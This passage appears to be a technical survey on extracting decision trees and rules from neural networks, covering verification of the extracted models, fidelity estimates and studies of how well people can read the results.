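In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán keep a network's convolutional layers and replace all the fully connected layers with one tree. They build on a 2024 method by Hada and colleagues. They train the tree on the activations that enter the replaced layers and the classes those layers output. The tree's tests are oblique, but a penalty on the weights limits each test to some of the neurons.

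Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán train the tree with Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO). Unlike CART, TAO starts with a complete tree and repeatedly improves its tests from the bottom level up. For each example that reaches a node, TAO finds which branch leads to the better prediction. It then fits new weights that send as many examples as possible down their better branches. If the penalty pushes all of a test's weights to zero, TAO removes the test.

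In a test on LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, the best tree had 12 leaves and 1,298 non-zero weights, compared with 59,134 parameters in the layers it replaced. It misclassified 11.7% of the test images, about one percentage point more than the network. The best CART tree, which tests one feature at each node, had 5,567 nodes and an error of 23.4%.

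Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán call the tree "approximately functionally equivalent" to the layers it replaces, meaning that the two give identical or very close predictions on the training and test data. They consider exact equivalence "overkill in practice", because real data occupy only a tiny part of the input space. Approximate equivalence is reasonable for someone who wants a smaller classifier for similar images, but it would not be enough for a safety proof, which also has to cover unusual inputs.

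Interventions on the original network provide some further evidence that the tree captures how the network works. When the researchers kept only the activations that certain tests used and set the rest to zero, the network could recognise only specific classes. The network and the tree also both misclassified an oddly shaped bag as a shoe. The relevant test focused on the area where a bag's top left corner would normally be. After the researchers drew in the missing corner, both models classified the image correctly. This is only one image, but it shows how a tree over hidden features can suggest an experiment on the network.

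### Verifying or replacing a controller

A controller has to choose an action in every state it encounters, so replacing one requires a whole-model tree. The tree doesn't have to be exactly equivalent to the network if it performs well. For example, the power-grid tree of Dmitruka and Freivalds often gave different outputs from the network but controlled the grid better. The internet traffic trees of Meng and colleagues performed almost as well as the original networks.

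If the network stays in use, a proof about a tree that only imitates it doesn't apply to the network. A proof about one of Chang and colleagues' exact trees does apply, and these trees can also speed up verification. Their MountainCar requirement concerned a narrow range of starting positions, but a targeted rule for that range would not have been enough. The car moves through many other states after it starts, and the proof depends on the controller's action at every step.

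Targeted rules are better suited to a requirement about a single decision. For example, one might need to prove only that a collision-avoidance network gives a certain advisory when the other aircraft is far away. A verifier can check that without building a tree. To find which inputs produce that advisory, one can use PREMAP, which can certify regions, or RF-ProVe, which finds simpler boxes that may contain a small share of exceptions.

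### Uses for rules over neurons

Rules over hidden neurons are most useful when the network stays in use, because it already computes the activations they need. Gopinath and colleagues describe several applications of the rules that Prophecy extracts.

Prophecy can use extracted rules to monitor a network while it runs. It labels each new prediction as correct, incorrect or uncertain, depending on which rules the activations satisfy. An earlier version searched through the rules one by one. The 2025 version can instead follow a single path through the stored decision tree, which reduced monitoring time by about 70% on average for image models. This doesn't mean that the network itself runs faster.

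The stored tree may also behave differently from the list of rules. The list contains only rules from pure leaves, so some inputs may not match any rule, whereas the tree's standard prediction function returns a label even for an impure leaf. Software that needs to identify uncertain cases should therefore check whether the leaf is pure.

How well a monitor works depends on its rules. A monitor using the MNIST rule for misclassified images described earlier would miss most of the network's mistakes. The CLIP rules did no better than chance, so a monitor using them would be useless even if it ran fast.

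Targeted rules can also help repair a network. The tool NNrepair uses Prophecy's rules for correct classifications as a specification of what a layer should do. It identifies suspicious neurons and incoming connections, and adds an unknown correction to the weights involved. It then runs the network on examples to derive constraints on these corrections, and a solver looks for values that satisfy them. If the repair changes only layers before the one a rule describes, a proof that relies only on the later layers remains valid, but an exact tree for the whole network would have to be rebuilt.

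Gopinath and colleagues also describe these uses:

- AntidoteRT protects against poisoned training data, which an attacker has altered so that a hidden trigger changes the network's output. It learns activation patterns from clean and poisoned examples, uses them to flag suspicious inputs, and guesses what the correct class would have been.
- In testing, the rules can supply labels for unlabelled data and measure how much of the network's behaviour a test suite exercises. Such labels can be wrong whenever a rule has exceptions on new data.
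- Developers can replace the predicted class with a feature that people understand and look for activation patterns that indicate it. These patterns can then link the network to written requirements.

Their overview describes using such rules for repair, protection against poisoning and test coverage, but gives no figures on how well these applications work.

Neuron rules can also help explain a single prediction. Prophecy frees one input feature at a time, as in the search for sufficient explanations described earlier, but the solver checks whether the layer pattern σ still holds instead of whether the class stays the same. If σ provably implies the class, the features that remain fixed guarantee the class. Each check involves only the layers up to σ, so it can take less computation than checking the whole network. But the explanation may include more features than necessary, because an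 input can violate σ and still get the same class.

Compositional verification, described earlier for aircraft collision avoidance, similarly combines A ⇒ σ and σ ⇒ B to prove A ⇒ B. The pattern σ only has to cover the inputs that satisfy A, not every input that leads to B, so a rule with low overall coverage can still be enough for a particular proof.

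## Checking a tree or a rule against the network

A bug, a rounding error or a gap in the data can make any extracted tree or rule wrong about the network. The right check depends on the claim:

| Claim | Test | What a pass establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Exact equivalence | Search the whole domain for an input where tree and network differ | They agree on every input in the domain |
| Equivalence on observed patterns, as in RENTT | Run the same search within each pattern that has a branch, and count the held-out inputs without one | They agree within those branches, which cover an estimated share of new inputs |
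| Targeted rule | Search for an input that meets the precondition but lacks the property | The rule has no exceptions |
| Fidelity | Compare outputs on random inputs from a stated distribution | The agreement rate lies in some interval, with stated confidence |

### Searching for a counterexample

A verification query describes a counterexample as a set of constraints on the input and output. A solver either finds an input that satisfies them or proves that none exists. For the two-neuron network from the earlier sections, the query x₁ > 1/2, x₂ > 1/2 and y ≤ 0 checks the rule "if x₁ > 1/2 and x₂ > 1/2, the class is A". No input satisfies all three constraints, so the rule is true. With more than two classes, each rival class requires its own query, and Prophecy uses Marabou in this way.

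A solver can check whether a tree is exactly equivalent to the network by testing each leaf's targeted rule. This takes at most L(K − 1) queries for a tree with L leaves and K classes. If the solver finds no counterexample, the tree and the network agree everywhere. The tree with the single test x₂ > 1/2 fails this check. In its class A leaf, the solver could find the input (0.1, 0.6), which turns both neurons off, so the network assigns it to class B. Adding the test x₁ + x₂ > 1 removes all such counterexamples.

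If the leaves hold formulas, the query is for an input where the network's output differs from the formula's by more than a small margin ε. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) calls the absence of such an input ε-equivalence, and agreement on the predicted class "Top-1 equivalence". The paper's tool compares a network with a pruned copy of itself by bounding the difference layer by layer. On particle-physics networks, it was typically more than 300 times faster than α,β-CROWN. But this method doesn't work for comparing a tree with a network, because the tree has no layers to match with the network's.

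The LinearizeNN benchmark shows that leaf-by-leaf checks can work on a fairly large network. The network has about 203,000 parameters but only four inputs, and it steers an aircraft along a taxiway. For each region of a piecewise linear model, a query checks whether the network's output there stays within a margin of the region's formula. Ladner and colleagues report that nine tools solved all 60 queries in the 2026 verification competition, proving 59 and finding a counterexample to the other.

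Anyone can check a counterexample by running it through the network. A solver's conclusion that no counterexample exists is harder to check, and solvers have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition's main track gave at least one wrong result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 such results, and the winner had one. A second solver is therefore worth running for an important claim.

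Rounding causes disputes too. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the input constraints, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output misses its constraint by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof. Someone checking a converted tree can likewise record disagreements very close to a threshold separately.

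### Why checking rules is hard in the worst case

Wurm studies the difficulty of checking four types of rule on ReLU networks:

- A propositional rule combines intervals for single features, such as "x₁ is between 1 and 2, or x₂ is above 5".
- An oblique rule uses weighted sums of features.
- An M-of-N rule applies when at least, exactly or at most m of n conditions hold.
- A monotonicity rule compares two inputs, as in "raising x₁ never lowers the score".

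Checking any of these types is co-NP-complete. If a rule is false, an activation pattern and a list of which conditions hold are enough to prove it quickly, because they reduce the problem to a linear program, much like the feasibility checks for tree branches. However, no known method always finds this evidence quickly or quickly rules it out.

To prove that the problem is hard, Wurm starts from 3SAT. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true, and each clause is an OR of three variables or their negations. Deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies such a formula is NP-complete. Wurm turns the formula into a network with one input xᵢ between 0 and 1 for each variable. The network uses the function

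f(z) = max(0, max(0, z) − max(0, z − 1)),

which limits z to the range from 0 to 1. It then works as follows:

1. For each variable, compute f(2xᵢ − 1), which is positive when xᵢ > 1/2, and f(1 − 2xᵢ), which is positive when xᵢ < 1/2. These stand for the variable and its negation.
2. For each clause, add the three matching values and apply f to the sum.
3. With q clauses, output max(0, the sum of the clause values − (q − 1)).

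The output reaches 1 only if every clause equals 1, so each clause must contain at least one positive term. Setting each variable to true if xᵢ > 1/2 and to false otherwise then satisfies the formula. Conversely, any satisfying assignment, written as zeros and ones, gives an output of 1. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" is therefore true exactly when the formula has no satisfying assignment. A method that could check every such rule quickly would also solve 3SAT quickly.

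Gopinath and colleagues tried to verify extracted rules in 2019, though Wurm later wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried this before.

### Consistent and exhaustive rule sets

Wurm calls a set of rules consistent if some network could obey all of them, and exhaustive if they leave at most one possible output for every input. Deciding whether a set is consistent, or whether it is exhaustive, is co-NP-hard for propositional, oblique and M-of-N rules. The proof for consistency combines a rule that the output is always 0 with rules that make it 1 whenever the inputs satisfy a given formula. These rules conflict exactly when the formula can be satisfied. Both questions are trivial for monotonicity rules, which are always consistent and never exhaustive because any network with a constant output obeys them all.

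In a further theorem that looks more damaging, Wurm proves that if a finite set of propositional, oblique or M-of-N rules is both consistent and exhaustive, the ReLU network it describes must compute a constant. This is because these rules can limit the output to a range but can't make it depend on the exact input. For the thermometer network, the rule "if x₁ − x₂ > 3, then y > 2" allows any value of y above 2. Wherever a network's output varies, shifting the inputs slightly inside a small region gives a different network that obeys the same rules.

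The theorem doesn't rule out exact trees, whose leaves hold formulas such as y = x₁ − x₂ − 1. It also doesn't apply to rules that only state the predicted class, because networks with different scores can predict the same class for every input. Rules from a single classification tree never contradict each other and give every input a class, so neither property needs checking.

### Why solvers still succeed on small networks

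Worst-case results describe how solving time grows for the hardest problems, but many real problems are small or far from the worst case. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) analyses the simple method of going through every linear region. With d inputs and h hidden layers of n neurons each, the time grows roughly like n^(hd), matching the region counts given earlier, so it stays manageable when there are few inputs and layers. The paper proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no method can do much better in the worst case.

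Real networks can be far easier to check. For the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks described earlier, the formula gives about 10^51, but three tools solved all 186 benchmark queries about them in 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per query. These tools use bounds that can settle many regions at once. Another benchmark turns random 3SAT formulas with up to 100 variables into networks, much as Wurm does. At least two tools solved all 100 of its queries.

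*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) shows that small random changes to the weights don't remove the hardness, so it doesn't depend on finely tuned weights. With noise of about 0.0005 on every weight, no exact method can be fast on average for every starting network, unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false. The result doesn't show that typical trained networks are hard to verify.

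Solvers sometimes run out of time on larger networks. In tests that Ladner and colleagues describe, α,β-CROWN failed to finish 5% of 60,000 queries about image classifiers within the limit of 1,000 seconds per query. For one network, it failed to finish 14%. Each query covered only tiny changes to one image, whereas an equivalence check would have to cover every possible image.

### Measuring fidelity

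When a search would take too long, the remaining option is to sample inputs. For models that output probabilities, *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines disagreement as the average of (g(x) − f(x))², where f is the network, g is the imitation and x comes from a stated distribution. This distribution may differ from the one used to train the imitation.

For predicted classes, one can estimate fidelity by counting disagreements. If a tree and a network disagree on 10 of 1,000 independent inputs, the estimated fidelity is 99%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 98.2% to 99.5%. RF-ProVe's bound for boxes is the special case in which the sample contains no exceptions.

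To choose a sample size in advance, *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences (Technical Report)* (2025) uses

n ≥ ln(1/ε) / (2γ²),

where γ is the permitted gap between observed and true fidelity and ε is the risk of a larger gap. For γ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this gives 14,979 inputs. The formula is cautious when fidelity is high. With 149 disagreements in a sample of that size, it guarantees a fidelity of 98.0%, while an exact binomial calculation guarantees 98.9%.

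Both calculations require independent inputs, but successive states from one run of a controller are usually similar. 20,000 states from 100 runs therefore carry less information than one state from each of 20,000 runs. It is safer to compute the agreement for each run and base the interval on those figures.

High average fidelity can also hide groups of inputs on which the models disagree more often. *Do Neural Networks Preserve Case Structure?* (2026) compares networks with simpler fitted models on three tasks. Both models must choose the same action if the winning action's score leads by more than twice the error in the fitted scores. On one task, 95.5% of inputs met this condition and overall agreement was 99.2%, but the models agreed on only 82.6% of the remaining inputs. Reporting fidelity separately for inputs with a narrow lead, and for each class and leaf, would reveal where agreement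 is lower.

### From single decisions to whole runs

Small disagreement rates add up when a controller makes many decisions in a row. If a tree agrees with the network 99% of the time at each step and the disagreements are independent, the chance of no disagreement in 200 steps is 0.99^200, or about 13%. To raise that chance to 95%, the tree would have to agree with the network about 99.97% of the time at each step.

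Real disagreements are rarely independent, and the same average fidelity is compatible with almost any share of runs being free of them. At 99% fidelity, a 200-step run contains two disagreements on average. This could mean that every run contains exactly two, or that 1% of runs disagree at every step and the other 99% match perfectly. The share of whole runs without a disagreement is therefore worth measuring, as is how often the tree and the network each crash or miss their goal.

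### Verifying drones through distilled trees

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, used trees to study teams of three to seven simulated drones. The drones move on a 20 × 20 grid, try to capture three targets, and send each other one of 128 messages. For each drone, CART learned a tree from 100,000 of the network's decisions. The results for five drones were:

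| Maximum depth | Tests per tree | Leaves per tree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | about 1,800 | about 1,801 | 97.9% |
| 20 | about 4,200 | about 4,201 | 98.3% |

The trees could split on 50 hand-made features, such as the distance to the nearest target. With only the 14 raw observations, fidelity at depth 15 was 78.2%.

Farooq and Iqbal then translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in random processes. They checked 18 properties concerning safety, progress and cooperation, and the model met 16 of them, including all five safety limits. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, against a limit of 1%. The model missed the other two requirements because the drones captured all the targets within 200 steps only 43.8% of the time, when the requirement was 50%, and didn't divide up their roles often enough.

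These figures depend on several estimates. At each leaf, the model sometimes takes a random action instead of the tree's choice, at a rate estimated from held-out data. It also calculates collisions for one pair of drones at a time, with the other drones' behaviour estimated from 1,000 simulated runs, and adds up the results. Farooq and Iqbal don't claim that the model is guaranteed to be cautious. For seven drones, they say that a worst-case estimation error of 1.68 percentage points would leave the collision risk well below the 1% limit, but that can't be right, because the error alone is larger than the limit.

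A proof about the trees doesn't carry over to the networks here. Farooq and Iqbal give the bound

p_network ≤ p_tree + Hε,

where p is the probability of an unsafe event, H is the number of steps and ε is the disagreement rate per step. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the bound on the collision probability is about 4.2. This is useless, since no probability exceeds 1. Keeping the bound below the 1% limit would take a fidelity of at least 99.9965%.

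They therefore also ran the original networks in 10,000 simulated episodes:

| Event | Tree model | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Leaving the permitted area | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Keeping a safe distance throughout | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Capturing all the targets | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The safety differences are small but probably real, because each is larger than the margin printed beside it, although Farooq and Iqbal write that they all lie within the 95% confidence intervals. Safety may match closely because only 7% of the disagreements occurred in states close to a collision, while 68% occurred in crowded areas with at least three other drones in communication range.

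The evidence that collisions are rare under the networks comes from the simulations and doesn't depend on the trees. The tree model is still useful for tracing which conditions lead to collisions and for recalculating the risks from other starting positions, but any new result would need to be checked separately on the networks.

### Fidelity to the network and accuracy on the real target

An imitation can match a network closely and still predict the real target poorly. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, demonstrates this with linear models instead of trees. For a network f that predicts a number, the linearity score is

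λ(f) = 1 − E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / Var(f(x)),

where g is the linear function, with a constant term, that best fits the network's outputs. A score of 1 means that g matches the network perfectly, and a score of 0 means that g does no better than a constant.

On a dataset of medical insurance costs, the linearity score was 0.92, so the linear imitation missed 8% of the variation in the network's outputs. Eshbaugh found that the network explained 87% of the variation in the actual costs, a linear model trained directly on the costs explained 78%, and the imitation explained only 67%. The network's advantage of nine percentage points over the direct linear model could lie mostly or entirely in the part the imitation missed.

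A linear imitation of the network can't be expected to beat a linear model fitted directly to the costs, which is designed to be their best linear predictor. But the gap is suspiciously large. If both linear models were the best possible fits on the same data, a simple linear correction could remove about 85% of the network's remaining error. An imperfectly fitted imitation or a small test set may better explain the gap.

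Eshbaugh also trained a network on Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of incomes. In that range, the linearity score was about 0.65 and the imitation's typical error was 0.199 higher than the network's. For the top tenth of incomes, the score was still about 0.65, but the imitation's error was 0.086 lower than the network's. For the bottom tenth, the score fell to 0.29, but the imitation's error was only 0.128 higher. Changes in fidelity therefore did not reliably indicate which model would predict prices better.

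For classifiers, fidelity limits how much the tree's accuracy can differ from the network's. If a tree and a network disagree on 1% of a set of inputs, their error rates on that set differ by at most one percentage point. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) uses this kind of reasoning to derive a guarantee about the original model's error from one about a simpler model's error.

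## Whether people can read the result

A tree can match a network on every input and still give a person little idea of how the network works. In the abstract of the first version of *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, from 11 October 2022, Aytekin called networks "interpretable by design" and the black-box view of them "obsolete". In the third version, from 25 October, Aytekin wrote only that the work "paves the way to tackle their black-box nature". This weaker claim is much easier to defend, because an exact conversion changes the form of the network's complexity without reducing it.

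### The size of an exact tree

Exact conversion usually produces long paths of oblique tests, each of which can use a weighted sum of all 784 pixels in a 28 × 28 image. The resulting trees are harder to read than the ones people picture when they call decision trees readable, which have short paths of axis-aligned tests, each on a single feature.

The MNIST network from the earlier sections, with four layers of 256 neurons, has about 400,000 weights. A full path through the converted tree tests all 1,024 hidden neurons, and at 784 weights per test, it contains about 803,000 weights. Explaining a single prediction this way would mean showing someone about twice as many numbers as the whole network contains. Feasibility checks can remove tests that have only one possible result, but each remaining test still has 784 weights. The tree may also have thousands of leaves, each with its own path.

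Counting nodes hides this problem. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) compares classifiers by the number of parameters they need to make a prediction, counting nodes for a tree and connections for a network. Counting nodes is reasonable when each node tests one feature, but it undercounts the parameters of an oblique tree, where each node has a weight for every feature.

Mouton and Davel write that their layer-by-layer trees give a clear interpretation only if the trees are "sufficiently concise". Monke and colleagues concede that the interpretability of their RENTT trees remains "theoretical in nature" without further simplification.

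### Feature importance from the leaf formulas

Monke and colleagues simplify the tree by ignoring its tests and reporting only the formula in the leaf. Suppose an input x reaches a leaf that computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + c.

The *effect* of feature j is its weight w_j, the amount the output changes when the feature increases by one unit. Its *contribution* is w_j x_j. The contributions and the constant c add up to the output. A network with several classes has a separate set of values for each class.

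For example, in the two-neuron network, the input (0.9, 0.6) reaches the leaf that computes y = 2x₂ − 1. The effects of x₁ and x₂ are 0 and 2, so their contributions are 0 × 0.9 = 0 and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Adding the constant −1 gives the score, 0.2.

Monke and colleagues define both quantities at three levels:

| Level | Effect | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Local (one input) | The weight w_j in the input's leaf | w_j x_j |
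| Regional (one leaf) | The same weight w_j | The average size of w_j x_j over the examples in the region, ignoring its sign |
| Global (whole dataset) | The average of w_j over all regions | The average of the regional contributions |

For regional and global contributions, they report the sign separately, as the direction of the feature's influence.

Averaging can hide a feature's influence. In the two-neuron network, x₁ has a weight of −1 in one region, 1 in another and 0 in the remaining two, so its global effect is zero. The global contribution avoids this cancellation. With uniform inputs, it is 0.25 for x₁ and 0.5 for x₂.

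The global averages also count every region equally, however few examples it contains. If 999 examples fall in a region where a feature has a weight of 1 and one falls in a region where the weight is 101, the global effect is 51. The average over examples is 1.1, which describes the dataset much better.

Local importance doesn't require a tree, because the effects are gradients that software can compute directly from the network. The tree helps mainly with regional and global importance, because it lists the regions and the examples that fall in each.

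### Tests with known answers

Monke and colleagues call their values "ground truth" and use them to judge five other methods. Three of these explain single predictions. LIME fits a linear model around one input. SHAP measures how the expected prediction changes as each feature's value becomes known, averaged over the possible orders of the features. BreakDown measures this change for just one order. The other two, Shapley effects and SAGE, measure feature importance across a whole dataset.

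The first test used a network that had learned y = |x| almost perfectly. RENTT gave an effect of −1 for negative x and 1 for positive x, as expected. SHAP's and BreakDown's contributions differed from RENTT's only by a constant 0.5, because SHAP and BreakDown measure from the average prediction. LIME's values formed plateaus that depended on its settings.

In the second test, a network learned y = 4a + b, plus a third feature with a weight close to zero. RENTT recovered the weight of 4 for a. Shapley effects put the importance of a at 0.057 and that of b at 0.0034, while SAGE put them at 0.054 and 0.0027. Monke and colleagues conclude that both methods greatly underestimate the features' importance and misrepresent how the features compare with each other.

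That conclusion is wrong because Shapley effects divide up the variance of the output, and SAGE divides up the improvement in predictions. For a weighted sum of independent features, with squared error, both equal the squared weight times the feature's variance, so a weight four times as large gives sixteen times the importance. If the inputs were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2, which would fit their reported average of 0.1, the correct values would be 0.053 for a and 0.0033 for b. Both methods came close to these values.

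The two-neuron network shows how two exact methods can disagree about a single prediction. With uniform inputs, the average score is 0. Learning that x₁ = 0.9 doesn't change the expected score, but learning that x₂ = 0.6 raises it to 0.1, and knowing both gives 0.2. SHAP averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be learned and assigns 0.05 to x₁ and 0.15 to x₂, whereas RENTT's contributions are 0 and 1.2. RENTT's zero is correct in that small changes to x₁ don't affect the score. But lowering x₁ to 0.3 changes the class to B, so a reader would be wrong to conclude from the zero that x₁ didn't matter.

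Contributions also depend on where a feature's scale starts. When the thermometers from the first section read 24 and 20 degrees Celsius, the leaf formula y = x₁ − x₂ − 1 gives contributions of 24 and −20. In kelvins, the same temperatures give contributions of 297.15 and −293.15, though the network's output is 3 in both cases. Monke and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1. This makes the comparison uniform, but the new zero isn't necessarily the right starting point.

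On classification tasks, the local methods differed from RENTT by about 1,700% to 10,400%. Much of this could come from a difference in scale. RENTT leaves out the final sigmoid or softmax, so its values describe raw scores. If the other methods explained probabilities, which can't exceed 1, their values would be much smaller.

Monke and colleagues applied each method to both a network and its equivalent tree, and BreakDown's values for the two differed by more than 200% on three classification datasets. They take this as a weakness of BreakDown, but it uses only a model's outputs, so two models with identical outputs should get identical values on the same data. A similar mismatch might explain the difference, as the software may have passed BreakDown raw scores from one model and probabilities from the other.

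"Ground truth" is a fair description of the leaf formula, which gives the network's exact computation in that region, but not of any one definition of importance. Monke and colleagues acknowledge that "importance" has several interpretations and that their comparison may favour their own.

### Giving the neurons names

Rules for a single output property can be much shorter than an exact tree, but a condition such as "neuron 12 is off", as in Prophecy's rules, means nothing to a person who doesn't know what neuron 12 responds to. Geng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Interpretable Logic Rules from Neural Networks*, try to supply that meaning with a method called NeuroLogic. For a fully connected network, it works as follows:

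1. For each class, find the neurons in a chosen layer that are on for at least 95% of the class's training inputs. Keep those that are specific to the class.
2. In the layer before, select the neurons that contribute most to them.
3. Choose a threshold for each selected neuron that best separates the class from the others. Each neuron now gives a condition that is either true or false.
4. Record which combinations of true and false conditions occur among the class's training inputs. Each combination becomes a rule for the class.
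5. Describe each condition in terms of the input, such as a range of feature values or a visible object.

Three short rules over eight hidden neurons classified the Iris flowers exactly as the network did. Geng and colleagues then translated the rules into thresholds on petal length and width. One rule classifies any flower with a petal length below a certain value as a setosa. The translated rules were easy to read and classified 95.83% of the flowers correctly, compared with 96.67% for an ordinary decision tree trained directly on the data.

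Image classifiers needed far more rules:

| Task | Network accuracy | Rule accuracy | Average number of combinations per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST test images | 97.64% | 89.38% | 1,636.5 |
| ImageNet photographs, with the ResNet50 network | 76.13% | 71.27% | 236 |

The MNIST rules consist of about 16,000 combinations for 60,000 training images, an average of fewer than four images per combination. No one could learn how the network works by reading them all. An image that matches rules for more than one class is left undecided, which is a sensible precaution but lowers the accuracy.

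The individual MNIST conditions are easier to understand because they use first-layer neurons, whose 784 weights can be arranged as a picture. One neuron responds to a 1 that leans left and another to a 1 that leans right, while two others respond to the upper and lower halves of a 5. But when Geng and colleagues replaced the neuron conditions with a simple count of overlapping bright pixels, accuracy fell to 83.44%, so the pictures leave out some of the information the neurons use.

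For ResNet50, the researchers highlighted the part of a photograph where a neuron responded most strongly. They then covered that part and checked whether the neuron's value fell below its threshold. A person looked at the highlighted parts of many photographs and named what they had in common. This produced rules such as "nose and ears and legs imply English springer", a breed of dog, and "tyres and truck body and truck head imply garbage truck".

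The first rule matched all 892 springer photographs and the second matched 779 of 904 garbage trucks. These figures measure coverage, but they don't show how many photographs of other dogs also satisfy the first rule. Taken literally, that rule would classify almost any dog as a springer. The neurons presumably respond to something more specific than the name "nose" conveys.

Covering part of a photograph shows whether a neuron depends on that part, but not which feature of it matters. AIhub's *Making Decision Trees Accurate Again: Explaining What Explainable AI Did Not* (2020) shows two photographs of water birds whose highlighted areas look almost the same, yet the network predicts an eared grebe for one and a horned grebe for the other.

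The names can also be inconsistent. Geng and colleagues first write that neuron 1196 responds to the surroundings of a garbage truck, such as the road and nearby buildings, but later write that it reliably picks out the body of the truck. If a second person named the neurons without seeing the first person's answers, comparing the two sets of names would show how often such disagreements occur.

### What user studies have measured

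Monke and colleagues did not test whether their importance values help people, though they suggest such a study. Other researchers have tested how well people use trees and rules, but most of these were much smaller than the ones exact conversion produces.

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people to work out the predictions of three kinds of model by hand and analysed the answers of 930. The models had two to five input features. Participants first computed the answer for one input and then said what it would be after a small change to that input. Each question had two possible answers, so someone guessing would get either question right 50% of the time and both right 25% of the time.

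| Model | First input correct | Changed input correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Tiny ReLU network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

On the changed input, people's accuracy with the network was within the margin of error of guessing. With trees, their accuracy fell as the number of steps in the calculation rose.

More than a third of participants got the logistic regression calculation wrong, even with a worksheet that led them through the arithmetic. That calculation compares one weighted sum with a cutoff, which is almost the same as a single oblique test in an exact tree, and a path through an exact tree can contain hundreds of such tests.

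Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, gave 69 people questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves. The depth of the leaf a person had to reach affected answering time more than any other property of the tree. When people only had to classify an example, a deeper leaf made them slower but not less accurate. How hard people found the trees had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves and 0.57 with the depth of the whole tree. A large tree can therefore look difficult but still be quick to use for inputs that reach a shallow leaf.

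Experience mattered more when the questions were harder. When asked to find something new in a tree, data-mining experts were right 89% of the time and students 64%. Participants also rated a tree with meaningful feature and class names 1.54 points easier to understand than one with random names, on a scale from −3 to 3. Reducing a tree from ten leaves to four raised the rating by 1.92 points. Naming the neurons in a rule could therefore help almost as much as making a tree much smaller, if the names are correct.

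Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much different kinds of complexity in a set of rules slow readers down. They invented food preferences and medical treatments for aliens so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each extra line in a set of rules added about one second to the time needed for a correct answer, and each extra term in a rule's output added about two. Each new concept, meaning a combination of conditions that appeared repeatedly in the rules, added about six seconds.

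People took 8 to 13 seconds longer when such a concept had its own name and definition than when it was written out in full each time. Rules over named neurons have the same drawback, because the reader has to learn what each name stands for before using the rule. None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. But Lage and colleagues told participants to put accuracy first and analysed only the 367 of 900 who passed a practice test, so this result may not hold for less careful readers.

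Changing the layout of rules can save readers as much time as shortening them. In *An Exploration And Validation of Visual Factors in Understanding Classification Rule Sets* (2021), placing each feature in its own column saved people about 19 seconds on a prediction task, and accuracy was close to 100% with or without the columns.

People don't always prefer the format they understand best. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a study in which 231 people predicted the actions of a simulated agent. They predicted more accurately with a tree than with a written description, but rated an improved version of the text as more useful. Participants with little computing experience did better with that text than with the tree, so the best format also depends on the reader.

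In *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018), people judged longer rules to be more plausible on two datasets, and shorter rules had no advantage overall. Someone choosing between extracted rules by plausibility might therefore prefer a long rule that is no more accurate than a shorter one.

These studies support small axis-aligned trees and short lists of rules. They don't cover oblique trees with hundreds of features or thousands of leaves. The closest evidence is a 2004 experiment, cited by Lage and colleagues, in which people preferred non-oblique tests.

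### Training a readable model instead

If people can only use small trees and short rules, one could train such a model directly instead of a network. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argued that an explanation that doesn't fully match a black box must be wrong about some inputs, while one that matches it perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. She also argued that readable models don't have to be less accurate, especially on data with meaningful features. In one example, a few rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use.

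Exact trees complicate this argument because they match the network perfectly and could replace it, but are no easier to read.

Some evidence from conversion supports Rudin. On the Iris dataset, an ordinary decision tree was slightly more accurate than the rules NeuroLogic extracted from a network. Monke and colleagues also found that some of their networks turned into a single linear formula, which suggested that the networks were more complex than the data required. Someone who finds this could use a linear model instead.

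Readable models have more difficulty with raw images. Kumar notes that early comparisons found an apparent gap in accuracy between transparent models and deep networks. Frosst and Hinton's soft tree was also less accurate than the network it learned from. A single pixel means little, so a readable rule about images needs features such as "tyre" or "ear". People usually get these features by training a network.

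A network can also help train the readable model. Craven and Shavlik's extracted trees were smaller and usually more accurate than trees that learned from the true labels. If such a tree replaces the network, people can read the model that makes the decisions, and its fidelity to the network no longer matters. This is compatible with Rudin's advice. Training can also penalise a network whenever the tree that imitates it grows too large. That may work for simple tasks, but an accurate tree for tasks such as image classification is likely to stay large.

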